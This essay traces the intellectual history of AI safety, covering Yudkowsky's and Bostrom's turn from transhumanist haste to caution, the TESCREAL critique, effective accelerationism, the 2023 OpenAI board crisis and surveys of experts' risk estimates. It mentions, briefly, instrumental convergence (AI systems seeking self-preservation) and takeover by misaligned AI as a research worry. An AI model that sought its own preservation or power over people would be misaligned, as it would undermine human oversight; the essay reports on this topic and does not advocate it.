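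One reader objected that real minds need not work this way. Yudkowsky agreed that humans don't maximise expected utility, but still defended the insight. His conclusion about risk depends only on the weaker claim that a machine can be very effective at reaching its goals even if those goals aren't good.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Eliezer Yudkowsky dates his change of mind to late 2002. He had argued that building AI was worth the risk of a mistake, but now thought that the mistake would have killed him and everyone else. He resolved not to go ahead until he knew it was safe, even though he lost the respect of other AI researchers when he told them "I'm not ready to write code."

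Almost all of this comes from what Yudkowsky remembered six years later. He admits he is unsure of the order of events, or even the year, and a reader remembered most of it happening about a year earlier. The institute's behaviour fits his account reasonably well. It launched a programming language called Flare in 2001 to help build AI, and cancelled it in 2003. Yudkowsky had given up the race, but he still wanted to build superintelligence himself, and in April 2003 he was hoping to recruit "extremely bright programmers".

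Some people around Yudkowsky shared most of his hopes but disagreed with him about how quickly to build advanced AI. In 2008 the institute helped to fund OpenCog, a project to build general AI led by Ben Goertzel, who was the institute's research director until 2010. Goertzel accepted that advanced AI carried risks, but in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)* he complained that he could find no clear argument for the institute's much stronger warnings. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, replied to Yudkowsky's essay that making AI friendly would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who waited was unlikely to be first.

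The institute's official purpose changed more slowly than Yudkowsky did:

| Years | Purpose, in brief |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | Create a friendly, self-improving AI |
| 2007–2009 | Develop safe general AI and a research community around it |
| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, and improve humanity's chances of surviving new technology |
| 2013–2015 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact |

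Even the 2013 version allowed the institute to build such an intelligence "as necessary".

### Bostrom and the cost of waiting

Bostrom took a more academic route. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and, according to Gleiberman, joined others who wanted to separate transhumanism from the Extropians' politics and make it respectable. Some of the transhumanists' change in language was deliberate. James Hughes, a member of this group, argued in a 2002 strategy document that transhumanists would win more support if they emphasised safety and fairness and accepted a role for government.

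In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom gave transhumanists a reason to stop hurrying. If humanity could settle the galaxies around us, even a one-second delay would cost more than 10²⁹ potential lives. That sounds like an argument for speed, but extinction would cost all of them. In a simple version of the argument, humanity has a chance $p$ of reaching a good future in space, which would last $T$ years and be equally good throughout. Waiting $d$ years raises the chance by $\Delta$. Waiting is then worthwhile if

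$$(p+\Delta)(T-d) > pT, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{d}{T} < \frac{\Delta}{p+\Delta}.$$

If the future would last a billion years and waiting raises the chance of reaching it from 50% to 51%, a delay of up to about 20 million years is worthwhile.

The calculation changes considerably if only people who are already alive count. About 150,000 people die each day, so if a superintelligence would end death, delaying it by a year would mean 55 million more deaths. That was about 0.9% of the six billion people alive in 2000, so a year's delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by at least 0.9 percentage points to be worthwhile. Longtermism, which critics often blame for the community's more extreme ideas, also gave transhumanists their best argument for patience.

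Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005, funded by a small part of a gift of more than £70 million from the technology writer James Martin. Two of its early researchers, Sandberg and the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, had also been Extropians. The institute's researchers at first worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, and Sandberg and Bostrom worked out what it would take to copy a human brain into a computer. The researchers also studied catastrophes, and Bostrom co-edited a 2008 book on the subject, to which Yudkowsky contributed.

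Ough attributes the institute's turn towards AI in the early 2010s to progress in machine learning. Bostrom was writing a book about catastrophic risks, and the chapter on AI grew until it became *Superintelligence* (2014). The institute largely wound down its work on enhancement, but its researchers hadn't necessarily stopped wanting enhancement. They liked to start neglected fields and then move on. Sandberg and Drexler stayed until the institute closed in April 2024, after years of conflict with the university's philosophy faculty.

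### LessWrong, effective altruism and ordinary engineering

Yudkowsky's search for programmers ended up creating a way for people to reach AI safety through an interest in clear thinking, without ever joining a transhumanist mailing list. In 2003 he hoped to attract programmers with a book on rationality. He eventually wrote it as a long series of blog posts, first on Overcoming Bias, which the economist Robin Hanson had started in 2006, and then, from 2009, on LessWrong. The institute described LessWrong as a key place to find recruits. Several of the institute's larger donors first came across the institute through his Harry Potter fan fiction.

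Others came through effective altruism. Toby Ord, one of the first researchers Bostrom hired, was giving away everything he earned above a modest allowance. In 2009 he met William MacAskill, then a graduate student, who helped him found Giving What We Can. Its members give 10% of their income to effective charities, and its early concern was poverty in developing countries. Ord connected effective altruists with Bostrom's researchers from the start, but the wider movement took longer to accept AI as a priority. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a charity evaluator popular with effective altruists, discussed the Singularity Institute's work with the donor Jaan Tallinn, and Dario Amodei joined their first telephone call. In 2012 Karnofsky published his reasons for not recommending the institute.

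The institute then became more professional. It sold its annual Singularity Summit, renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013, and announced that it would do less public outreach and more mathematics. *Timeline of AI safety* dates the field's separation from transhumanism to this period. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the foundation Karnofsky went on to lead, made AI safety a priority. In 2017 it gave the institute $3.75 million and OpenAI $30 million.

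*Superintelligence* had meanwhile introduced the argument to people far outside these circles. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and Sam Altman called it the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI. Musk also paid for the first large programme of technical safety research. But in 2015 he and Altman helped found OpenAI, partly out of the same worries, so some of Bostrom's readers ended up building the technology he had warned about. Yudkowsky's fear of nanotechnology had similarly once made him want AI sooner.

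*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) could be understood without any of this background. Its main example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because it was never instructed not to. Paul Christiano, one of its authors, had also spent time at Bostrom's institute, so the paper shared people and problems with the earlier work but dropped the transhumanist vocabulary. A machine learning researcher could now work on AI safety without taking a position on immortality, or even on superintelligence.

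### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and Torres's acronym covers the four movements named earlier plus Extropianism, singularitarianism (Yudkowsky's creed in 2000) and cosmism, which is close to Extropianism. They argue that all seven are so entangled that they form a single bundle, and that its ideas about intelligence descend from early twentieth-century eugenics. In Silva's summary of their argument, believers imagine both a technological paradise and an apocalypse, and fear of the apocalypse makes them want to build superintelligence first.

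The historical part of this is largely right. The same few people appear on the Extropians' list, at both institutes and around LessWrong, and *The Plan to Singularity* is a clear example of fear motivating a race. But worries about controlling AI also have other origins. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about machines pursuing purposes we hadn't properly specified, and the legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the danger in a 2004 book, apparently without drawing on Bostrom or Yudkowsky.

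Critics often support the link to eugenics by citing an email that Bostrom sent to the Extropians' list in 1996, in which he wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people. He published it himself in January 2023, after hearing that Torres was likely to do so, and called it disgusting. He also wrote that whether genes contribute to differences between groups was outside his expertise, which many critics found inadequate. The email is evidence about Bostrom, and perhaps about what people felt able to write on that list, but it is very weak evidence about the views of someone who joined the field in 2025 after taking an online course.

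Brennan's essay *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, in the magazine Asterisk, makes a broader version of this point. Brennan argues that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as if they held them all, although many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan grants that the acronym identifies assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both expect AI to transform the future and think our descendants should spread among the stars. Similarly, American Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections but have different programmes.

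Brennan also argues that the dispute is mostly about facts. Most people who worry about AI expect it to become dangerous within decades, so they don't need to count trillions of future people to justify their concern. This seems right about the case for preventing extinction, but less convincing about how long to wait for the benefits, where the answer depends heavily on whether future people count, as Bostrom's argument shows.

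Critics have some good replies. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) points out that Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk includes a failure to reach technological maturity. A fair and sustainable world that never made much technological progress would therefore count as a catastrophe alongside nuclear war. People who borrow the term may adopt some of its values without noticing. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, a conversation published by Sirius, Torres likewise says that the concept shifted attention from the deaths of people now alive to the loss of humanity's potential. But Sirius, who edited the transhumanist magazine h+ from 2007 to 2010, found this a "bizarre iteration of transhumanism". He remembered people talking mostly about life extension, so the TESCREAL bundle may not describe even all transhumanists of that time.

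Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who became head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2015, now argue against building superintelligence. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* contends that they would still regard never building it as a catastrophe, because they want the utopia that a controllable version could bring. That is plausible, given Yudkowsky's history, and it would mean that he still hopes for superintelligence but no longer wants to rush to build it. For now, he and a critic who never wants superintelligence can support the same ban, but they would disagree once somebody had a convincing way to control it.

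### A Trojan horse?

Gleiberman makes the stronger claim that effective altruism is a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". On her account, its leaders and funders presented transhumanist projects as the next step in humanitarian aid, and later replaced promises of paradise with warnings of disaster. She calls the second tactic "inoculation", meaning admitting a project's faults early to protect it from criticism. In her view, this allowed the leaders and funders to call for safety while continuing to promote the same technologies.

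Gleiberman's best evidence is how early the language of effective giving appeared. In 2002, seven years before Ord met MacAskill, the Singularity Institute asked donors whether a small donation could do more good anywhere else. The life-extension campaigner Aubrey de Grey similarly claimed in 2006 that research on ageing would save more lives than feeding the hungry. Gleiberman also finds that the projects the FTX Future Fund promoted in 2022 closely resemble the Extropians' old list of goals.

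This shows that effective altruism took a good deal from transhumanism, but not that anyone planned it, as the Trojan horse theory claims. GiveWell's refusal to recommend the Singularity Institute is evidence against a plan, and so is the fact that Ord gave much of his income to fight poverty while working for Bostrom. It seems more likely that people who cared about both subjects persuaded their friends, who found some of the arguments good.

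The inoculation theory is also hard to disprove, because members' praise of AI can be read as promoting it and their warnings as protecting it from criticism. Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence than statements. A public relations exercise would not have required Yudkowsky to stop his own project, and people who only want to make AI acceptable have little reason to demand a ban on it. The theory is a much better fit for a company that sells AI while warning of extinction than for Yudkowsky after 2002.

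### How surveys could settle it

Gleiberman, Torres and Brennan mostly argue from documents, prominent people and personal knowledge of the movements. A survey could test their claims about the movements' other members, as long as it asked separately whether people hope for superintelligence and how soon they want it. It might ask whether it would be a tragedy if humanity flourished for a million years without ever creating superintelligence, and how long people would be willing to wait for superintelligence in return for a slightly lower risk of extinction. Counting how often forum posts mention transhumanism would measure only the language people use.

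How the answers correlate matters as much as how many people give each one. Suppose 60% of respondents are transhumanists and 60% are longtermists. About 36% would hold both beliefs if the two were unrelated, but close to 60% would if nearly everyone who held one also held the other. The survey should also put the same questions to machine learning researchers outside the community, since many technologists may like the idea of living much longer whether or not they worry about AI.

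LessWrong's reader surveys have included questions about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. The answers give some indication of readers' transhumanist hopes, but not of how quickly they want superintelligence. The surveys also miss people who work on AI safety but never visit the forum.

It would also help to know when each respondent joined. Yudkowsky's reversal is unusually well documented, but one man's change of mind can't explain why a whole field talks differently. If people who joined before 2013 are still mostly transhumanists and later arrivals mostly aren't, the community changed through recruitment, even if hardly anyone abandoned a belief. This is likely for published research at least, since most of the recent conference papers on safety have no known tie to the community.

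## The break with accelerationists

In 2000 Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, without interference from politicians. He had long since changed his mind by 2022, when a few pseudonymous Twitter users took up a position much like his old one, called it "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, and treated people like him as the enemy. By then, people who shared his worries about advanced AI had helped to found three of the companies racing to build it.

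### Careful people start AI companies

DeepMind came first, founded in 2010 by Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg had told Yudkowsky that waiting probably meant losing the race. Two early investors, Tallinn and Peter Thiel, also gave money to the Singularity Institute. The founders made Google promise to set up an ethics board when it bought DeepMind in 2014.

Musk, another early investor, did not trust Google with the technology. By his account, Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "speciesist" for caring whether machines replaced people. Musk helped to found OpenAI the next year and recruited the researcher Ilya Sutskever, which is a big reason he and Page are no longer friends, according to Fortune (2023). Dodds, in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, calls OpenAI's ambition noble but paradoxical. OpenAI planned to build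 artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at any task, before anyone else did, to ensure that it benefited everyone. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI gave Karnofsky a seat on the board.

Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela left OpenAI in 2020. Drew, a reporter at The Information, attributes their departure to disagreements over how to run an AI company, given the technology's pace and risks. They founded Anthropic with other former colleagues. Tallinn led its first funding round, and Bankman-Fried's FTX invested about $500 million in 2022.

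All three companies relied on some version of the argument that careful builders should lead. Somebody will build very powerful AI anyway, so it had better be someone who worries about it. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is $r$ if a careless company gets there first and $c$ if a careful one does. Founding a careful company raises the chance that a careful one wins by $g$, but the extra competition makes everyone hurry, which adds $s$ to the risk. Founding it is worthwhile if

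$$g(r-c) > s.$$

If the risk is 20% when a careless company wins the race and 10% when a careful one does, a company that raises the chance of a careful winner by 30 percentage points reduces the risk by three points. If it also adds four points by speeding up the race, the world would have been safer without it. Nobody knows how to measure this added risk, $s$, and founders have obvious reasons to think it is small. The argument also depends on a careful company staying careful once it needs billions of dollars from investors. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, and Anthropic's founders came to disagree with OpenAI, so each group used the same argument to start a new competitor.

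### From Nick Land to Marc Andreessen

A user called Beff Jezos introduced the e/acc movement in a tweet in May 2022, quoted in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. That July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) explained the idea in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from a contested theory by the physicist Jeremy England, in which matter tends to reorganise itself to capture and dissipate more energy. They argue that living things do this well, intelligent ones do it better, and companies and markets do it better still. They conclude that the universe favours larger and smarter civilisations, and that people should help bring them about. In practice this means climbing the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they use the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy.

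Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and now ran a start-up called Extropic.

In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres objects that Verdon presents a speculative theory as settled science, and that we can't infer what we ought to do from what the universe tends to do. A reader of the *Notes* illustrated the second point with a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because her body will nourish the soil. It is also unclear why anyone should campaign for something the laws of physics already favour.

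The movement's politics don't depend on the physics, however. Beff Jezos and bayeslord borrow a theorem from the biologist Ronald Fisher, which they state as

$$\frac{d\bar w}{dt} \propto \mathrm{Var}(w),$$

where $\bar w$ is the average fitness of a population and $\mathrm{Var}(w)$ is how much fitness varies within it. On this view a society adapts quickly if it lets people try many different things. Regulators reduce the variety, and they do so on the basis of simple models of a system too complicated to predict. But natural selection works by discarding failures, which requires that something survives them. If one failed experiment with AI could kill everyone, more variety would mean more chances of that happening.

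E/acc draws partly on Nick Land, a British philosopher who in the 1990s described capitalism as a force that was remaking society for its own ends, and who later moved to the far right. The *Notes* credit him with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. According to Breland, e/acc's proponents keep their distance from him. Torres connects Land with the supposedly inevitable disintegration of the human species, whereas e/acc promises growth and flourishing.

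*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) gave these ideas a much larger audience that October. Andreessen names Land, Verdon's pseudonym and bayeslord among his "patron saints", and takes the phrase "techno-capital machine", meaning the combination of technology and markets, from Land. He argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that lasting growth has to come from technology because populations are shrinking and resources are limited. He wants to raise everyone to the energy use of rich countries and then multiply that by 1,000. At the American level of roughly 9 kilowatts a person, this comes to over 70,000 terawatts, or about two fifths of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Nearly all of that energy would end up as heat, so the target makes sense only if most of it is used in space.

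Andreessen insists that machines will always work for us, while Verdon, who calls himself a post-humanist, thinks intelligence will have to leave biology behind to reach the stars. Many supporters care about neither vision. The investor Nick Davidov told Dodds that for him e/acc was about solving present problems. DT Next's *The Automation Race*, which reprints a column by Kevin Roose, quotes one of the movement's originators, who wanted an ideology "where the engineers and builders are heroes". That aim probably explains much of the movement's appeal to engineers who were tired of hearing that their work might end the world.

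### The case for acceleration

The best accelerationist argument is that licensing advanced AI would leave a few companies and officials, who might be incompetent or corrupt, in charge of the most important technology in the world. Large companies often help to write complicated rules, and can afford to comply with them when small competitors can't. The *Notes* observe that a centralised system fails badly when the people at its centre fail. Andreessen lists monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture among his enemies, along with central planning.

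Accelerationists defend open models, which anyone can download, run and modify. They argue that if thousands of people have powerful AI, no single company or government can dominate the rest, and good systems can protect people from bad ones.

OpenAI's history supports part of this. Its founders wanted to keep AGI from serving a few people's interests, yet Altman testified that Musk pushed early on for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Safety researchers share the fear of concentrated control. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's team preparing for AGI, testified that the team was particularly worried about a few companies controlling too much of AI's capability, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports.

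Open models are a less convincing safeguard against accidents and weapons. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers but can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Many systems trained in similar ways may also share the same flaw. Andreessen also has a financial interest, since his firm invests in AI start-ups that would bear the costs of regulation.

### Where they disagree

Verdon puts the chance that AGI causes an existential catastrophe at zero or nearly zero. If only people now alive count, a year's delay is justified only if it cuts the risk of extinction by at least about 0.9 percentage points, so someone who thinks the total risk is smaller than that would reject any such delay. Andreessen says that slowing AI will lead to deaths, and compares deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented to murder. If he is right about the risk, he is exaggerating a reasonable point.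 But if the risk is 10%, a delay that halved it would save far more people now alive than would die because of the delay.

Accelerationists might not support regulation even if they were persuaded that the risk is 10%, because they also doubt that anyone can steer the technology. According to Torres, most are libertarians who would trust the market to deal with the danger even if it were real. Safety advocates think research and law can change the outcome. They want governments to require precautions, and some want a pause. Yudkowsky goes furthest and has called for a worldwide ban backed by military force, which libertarians would find especially frightening.

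Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) studied a closely related dispute in *Why They Disagree*. They used three language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, they compared 9,182 pairs of arguments, of which 82% had incompatible conclusions. For these pairs, they identified the root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled the others.

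| Type of claim | Share of root disagreements | Share of all claims in the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

One example compares the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. Both consider extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with defences keeping pace as they have for earlier technologies. Yampolskiy replies that there is no second chance after extinction.

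This finding suggests that evidence could narrow the gap, but it concerns podcast guests, and many optimists are not accelerationists. Values may matter more for e/acc itself. The safety researcher Andrew Critch told Dodds that many people in the movement either don't believe in the threat of extinction "or think that it's okay". The first group disagrees with him about a forecast, but better forecasts could not win over the second.

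There is little other data on the break. The 111 experts surveyed in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* divided over whether AI is a controllable tool, but Verdon fits neither group well, since he doubts that anyone can control AI's development and welcomes it anyway. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation, so some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with such ideas. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) analysed 931,640 Reddit posts and rated 30% of posts as toxic in communities for supporting, opposing or debating AI, compared with 4.4% in general AI communities. But the opponents of AI in these communities may include people who have never heard of e/acc, such as illustrators angry that their artwork was copied.

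Nobody can count accelerationists the way McAleese counts safety researchers. When the pronatalist campaigner Malcolm Collins went looking for allies in e/acc, he found no conferences or foundations, only memes, blog posts and a loose network. Dodds describes one San Francisco gathering of about 65 people. A yearly study of who follows whom on Twitter would be a good start, but nobody seems to have published one.

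### A family dispute?

Torres calls the conflict a family dispute and says that on a map of ideologies five feet wide, e/acc and effective altruism would be an inch apart, with AI ethics about three feet from both. Longtermists and accelerationists share a fear of stagnation, as well as the hopes for AI and space that Brennan noted, and neither group rules out a future in which most minds are digital. Verdon himself has said that the two movements agree on quite a few things.

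This is a fair description of some leading longtermists' hopes for the distant future, but it is less accurate for those who just want to avoid dying in an AI disaster. How close the groups are also depends on the issue. Safety and ethics researchers often want similar laws to restrict AI companies in the next few years, and accelerationists oppose both groups. Andreessen's list of hostile ideas includes "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" as well as "existential risk".

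### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, accusing him of not being consistently candid with it. Four directors made the decision: Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered Altman a job, and within a week he was chief executive again. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats.

Accelerationists immediately blamed AI safety advocates for Altman's firing. An AI entrepreneur called it a "doomer terrorist opening salvo", Andreessen tweeted "E/acc!", and Verdon said nobody would trust doomers again. Their interpretation was plausible. Two board members, Toner and McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, and Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy. A month earlier, Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. OpenAI's charter also put its duty to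 humanity above profit, so the board's job included stopping a reckless chief executive. Fortune (2025) still wrote that people had first attributed the firing to concerns about Altman's leadership and communication, "particularly regarding AI safety".

Some later evidence also fits the accelerationists' reading. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever testified that the directors discussed merging with Anthropic that weekend, with Anthropic's leaders taking charge, and that Toner seemed the most supportive. When executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and said this was inconsistent with its mission, Toner replied that it would be consistent.

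Both events came after the firing, and the evidence suggests it had other causes. Sutskever had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo at their request. He began it by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, and was waiting until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. Sutskever was hardly part of a united safety faction. He thought Toner's article was close to obviously inappropriate, had at one point supported removing her from the board, and was very unhappy about the proposed merger.

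The other witnesses in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI gave similar accounts. Toner described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026). McCauley said the directors doubted whether they could trust what he told them. Mira Murati, who supplied most of Sutskever's screenshots, said Altman told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). But she wanted him to stay and feared the company would fall apart.

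A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, likewise found a breakdown in trust and found that the firing did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The summary deserves some caution, since OpenAI wrote it and had customers to reassure. The former directors also had a reason to play down any fear of extinction after being ridiculed. Sutskever's memo is better evidence because he wrote it before the firing, for readers who already shared his concerns, but he relied heavily on Murati and did not check her claims with the people involved.

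Safety was still a factor in Altman's firing. One allegation was that he had misled colleagues about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed a safety review, though Sutskever admitted that he knew of this only second-hand. McCauley worried about weak oversight because the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". A director could hold that view without wanting to slow AI down. Most plausibly, the board fired Altman because it didn't trust him, and some directors thought trust mattered more at a company trying to build AGI. A person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that existential risk played little role, and that the main fear was Altman's growing power within the company. That fear is closer to what accelerationists say about regulators than to what they said about the board.

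Sam Altman does not fit the accelerationist label well. He spent much of 2023 warning politicians about existential risk and asking for regulation, while also moving quickly to sell AI.

The crisis nevertheless damaged the safety community. Torres reports that some effective altruists thought it might hurt their reputation as badly as the collapse of FTX. Campbell was concerned that the new directors had less safety experience, and by the end of 2024 OpenAI had dissolved her team and the one working on controlling superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Dodds that competition now mattered more than anybody's ideology. In May 2026 the jury sided with Altman over Musk, who plans to appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The case concerned whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle why the board acted.

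### The split by December 2026

After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, accelerationists had allies in government. Several technology investors had backed him in the hope of lighter regulation, and in February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. They were later disappointed. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* argues that they had methodically sabotaged themselves ("decel", short for decelerationist, is the movement's insult for people who want to slow down). The alliance was always awkward, because accelerationists distrust central control and a president has a great deal of it.

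The heads of the leading companies have meanwhile moved the other way. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him. When Amodei proposed legislation in November, Trump's adviser David Sacks called it "regulatory capture", the same charge Andreessen had made against regulation in 2023. The suspicion is reasonable, since a rule that slows everyone down suits whoever is ahead. But the argument that careful people should build AI always implied that they would slow down once it became dangerous enough, and they can't do that alone without losing the lead.

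## What surveys show about beliefs

The heads of the leading AI companies called for slower development in 2026, but their statements are poor evidence of what several thousand less famous people think. Surveys ask those people directly, though most record only one group's answers on one occasion, which makes them easy to misread. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development, and suggests that unease is "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners". That may well be true, but a single percentage can't show that researchers used to feel differently.

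### What would prove drift

Researchers can track a community's beliefs by asking comparable samples the same question in different years, or by surveying the same people again. Both methods can show whether the average has moved, but only the second can show whether anyone changed their mind, because the average also moves when people join or leave the community (the composition effect).

Suppose the members who stay have an average belief of $s_1$ in the earlier year and $s_2$ in the later one. The people who leave had an average of $l$ and made up a share $u$ of the earlier group. The people who join have an average of $j$ and make up a share $v$ of the later group. The group's average then changes by

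$$(s_2 - s_1) + v(j - s_2) - u(l - s_1).$$

The term $s_2 - s_1$ is members changing their minds, and the rest is the composition effect.

Suppose a community of 100 people puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 40% on average. Twenty of them, who average 60%, burn out and leave. The 80 who stay average 35%, and 120 newcomers average 20%. If nobody changes their mind, the community's average falls to 26%. The departures account for five points of the fall and the newcomers for nine. Even if the 80 who stayed had become more worried, going from 35% to 40%, the average would have fallen to 28%.

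This matters a lot for AI safety because the field has grown so fast. McAleese counted about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, so newcomers would make up about 64% of the later group even if nobody had left. A change in the community's average belief over those years could easily come mostly from people joining and leaving, rather than from people changing their minds. Most surveys also report medians, for which the sum above is not exact.

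### The field's leaders in February 2026

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders and prominent thinkers who work on existential risk. Before the 2026 summit, the organisers surveyed attendees, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. The median probability they gave for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The mean was higher, at 34%, because a minority gave very high figures, including nine people who gave 70% or more. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

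The 25% covers more than the chance that AI kills everyone, because the question included both extinction and disempowerment, from any cause. Respondents also interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One didn't count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they are today were no longer around. Another put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely.

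The organisers defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of this by 2033, and half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. Because those roles include manual jobs such as building and cutting hair, several respondents said they would have given earlier dates for office work alone.

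The organisers also asked whether the community should put more or fewer resources into various problems "on the current margin". Of the 59 respondents, 43 (73%) wanted more work on human takeover using AI, such as a dictatorship that makes itself permanent. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), the average response was +0.78 for this problem and −0.14 for takeover by misaligned AI, the community's traditional worry. The very slight lean towards less work on misaligned AI came almost entirely from respondents who expected AGI after 2032. Those who expected it sooner leaned towards more work on the problem.

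Only 15% of respondents included technical safety research among the three sub-fields they thought most needed significantly more resources. It ranked tenth of 14 options, behind advocacy, policy and governance, and relations between China and the United States, among others. This does not necessarily show a turn from engineering to politics, because a question about where more resources are needed measures neglect as well as importance. Someone who thinks misaligned AI is the greatest danger could reasonably choose advocacy if they also think technical research on misalignment already gets most of the money. One respondent said their answers focused on what seemed most neglected.

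### Who was in the room

A critic from within the field objected to presenting these answers as the view of AI safety's leaders. The critic said the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with one cluster of ideas, given them memos by some of the cluster's most prominent proponents, and then polled them. The memos promoted work on human takeover, which then came top in the poll. The critic guessed that the cluster represented perhaps 30% of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

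The organisers accepted that an event about existential risk selects people who worry about it. They doubted that the memos had much influence. They had highlighted some memos at first but soon ranked them all by attendees' votes, and some of the highlighted memos ranked below others. Many attendees had also probably answered the survey before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda.

This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about the memos, but it doesn't deal with the guest list, because the same guests voted on the memos. Another commenter named five camps outside the cluster, including the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, academic machine learning and Anthropic. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The survey is therefore useful evidence of what an influential part of the community thought in February 2026,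 but a different guest list could have produced quite different priorities.

### Comparing it with earlier surveys

Researchers had surveyed the community about existential risk at least twice before, and it is tempting to line the results up.

| Year | Respondents | What they estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 75 safety and governance researchers | An existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% |
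| 2021 | 44 people working on long-term AI risk | A future drastically worse than it could have been, because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended | 30% | 40% |
| 2026 | 59 summit attendees | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |

The table is not good evidence that worry tripled in a year and then eased slightly. The 2020 and 2021 surveys went to several of the same organisations, and the 2020 question was in one way broader because it included deliberate misuse, so the 2020 median should, if anything, have been higher than the 2021 median.

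Part of the explanation is that five of the 27 respondents who named an employer in the 2021 survey worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared with one of 43 in 2020. A member of the institute's staff ran the 2021 survey. The five respondents from the institute had a mean of 80%, and leaving them out would lower the overall mean from 40% to about 35%.

The format may have mattered too. In 2020 respondents chose from a list that began at 0.0001% and had 14 options below 10% but only two above 90%, which could make a low answer seem normal. In 2021 they wrote a number. If differences like these can triple a median within about a year, the fall from 30% in 2021 to 25% in 2026 is no evidence that the community has become less worried. The samples are also small. Even if both had been random and their answers as spread out as those at the summit, a six-point difference between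 the means could easily have arisen by chance.

Insiders' impressions are not a reliable substitute for surveys. In 2017 the same staff member predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a risk much like one in the 2021 survey. When he later asked, 11 of 19 (58%) did.

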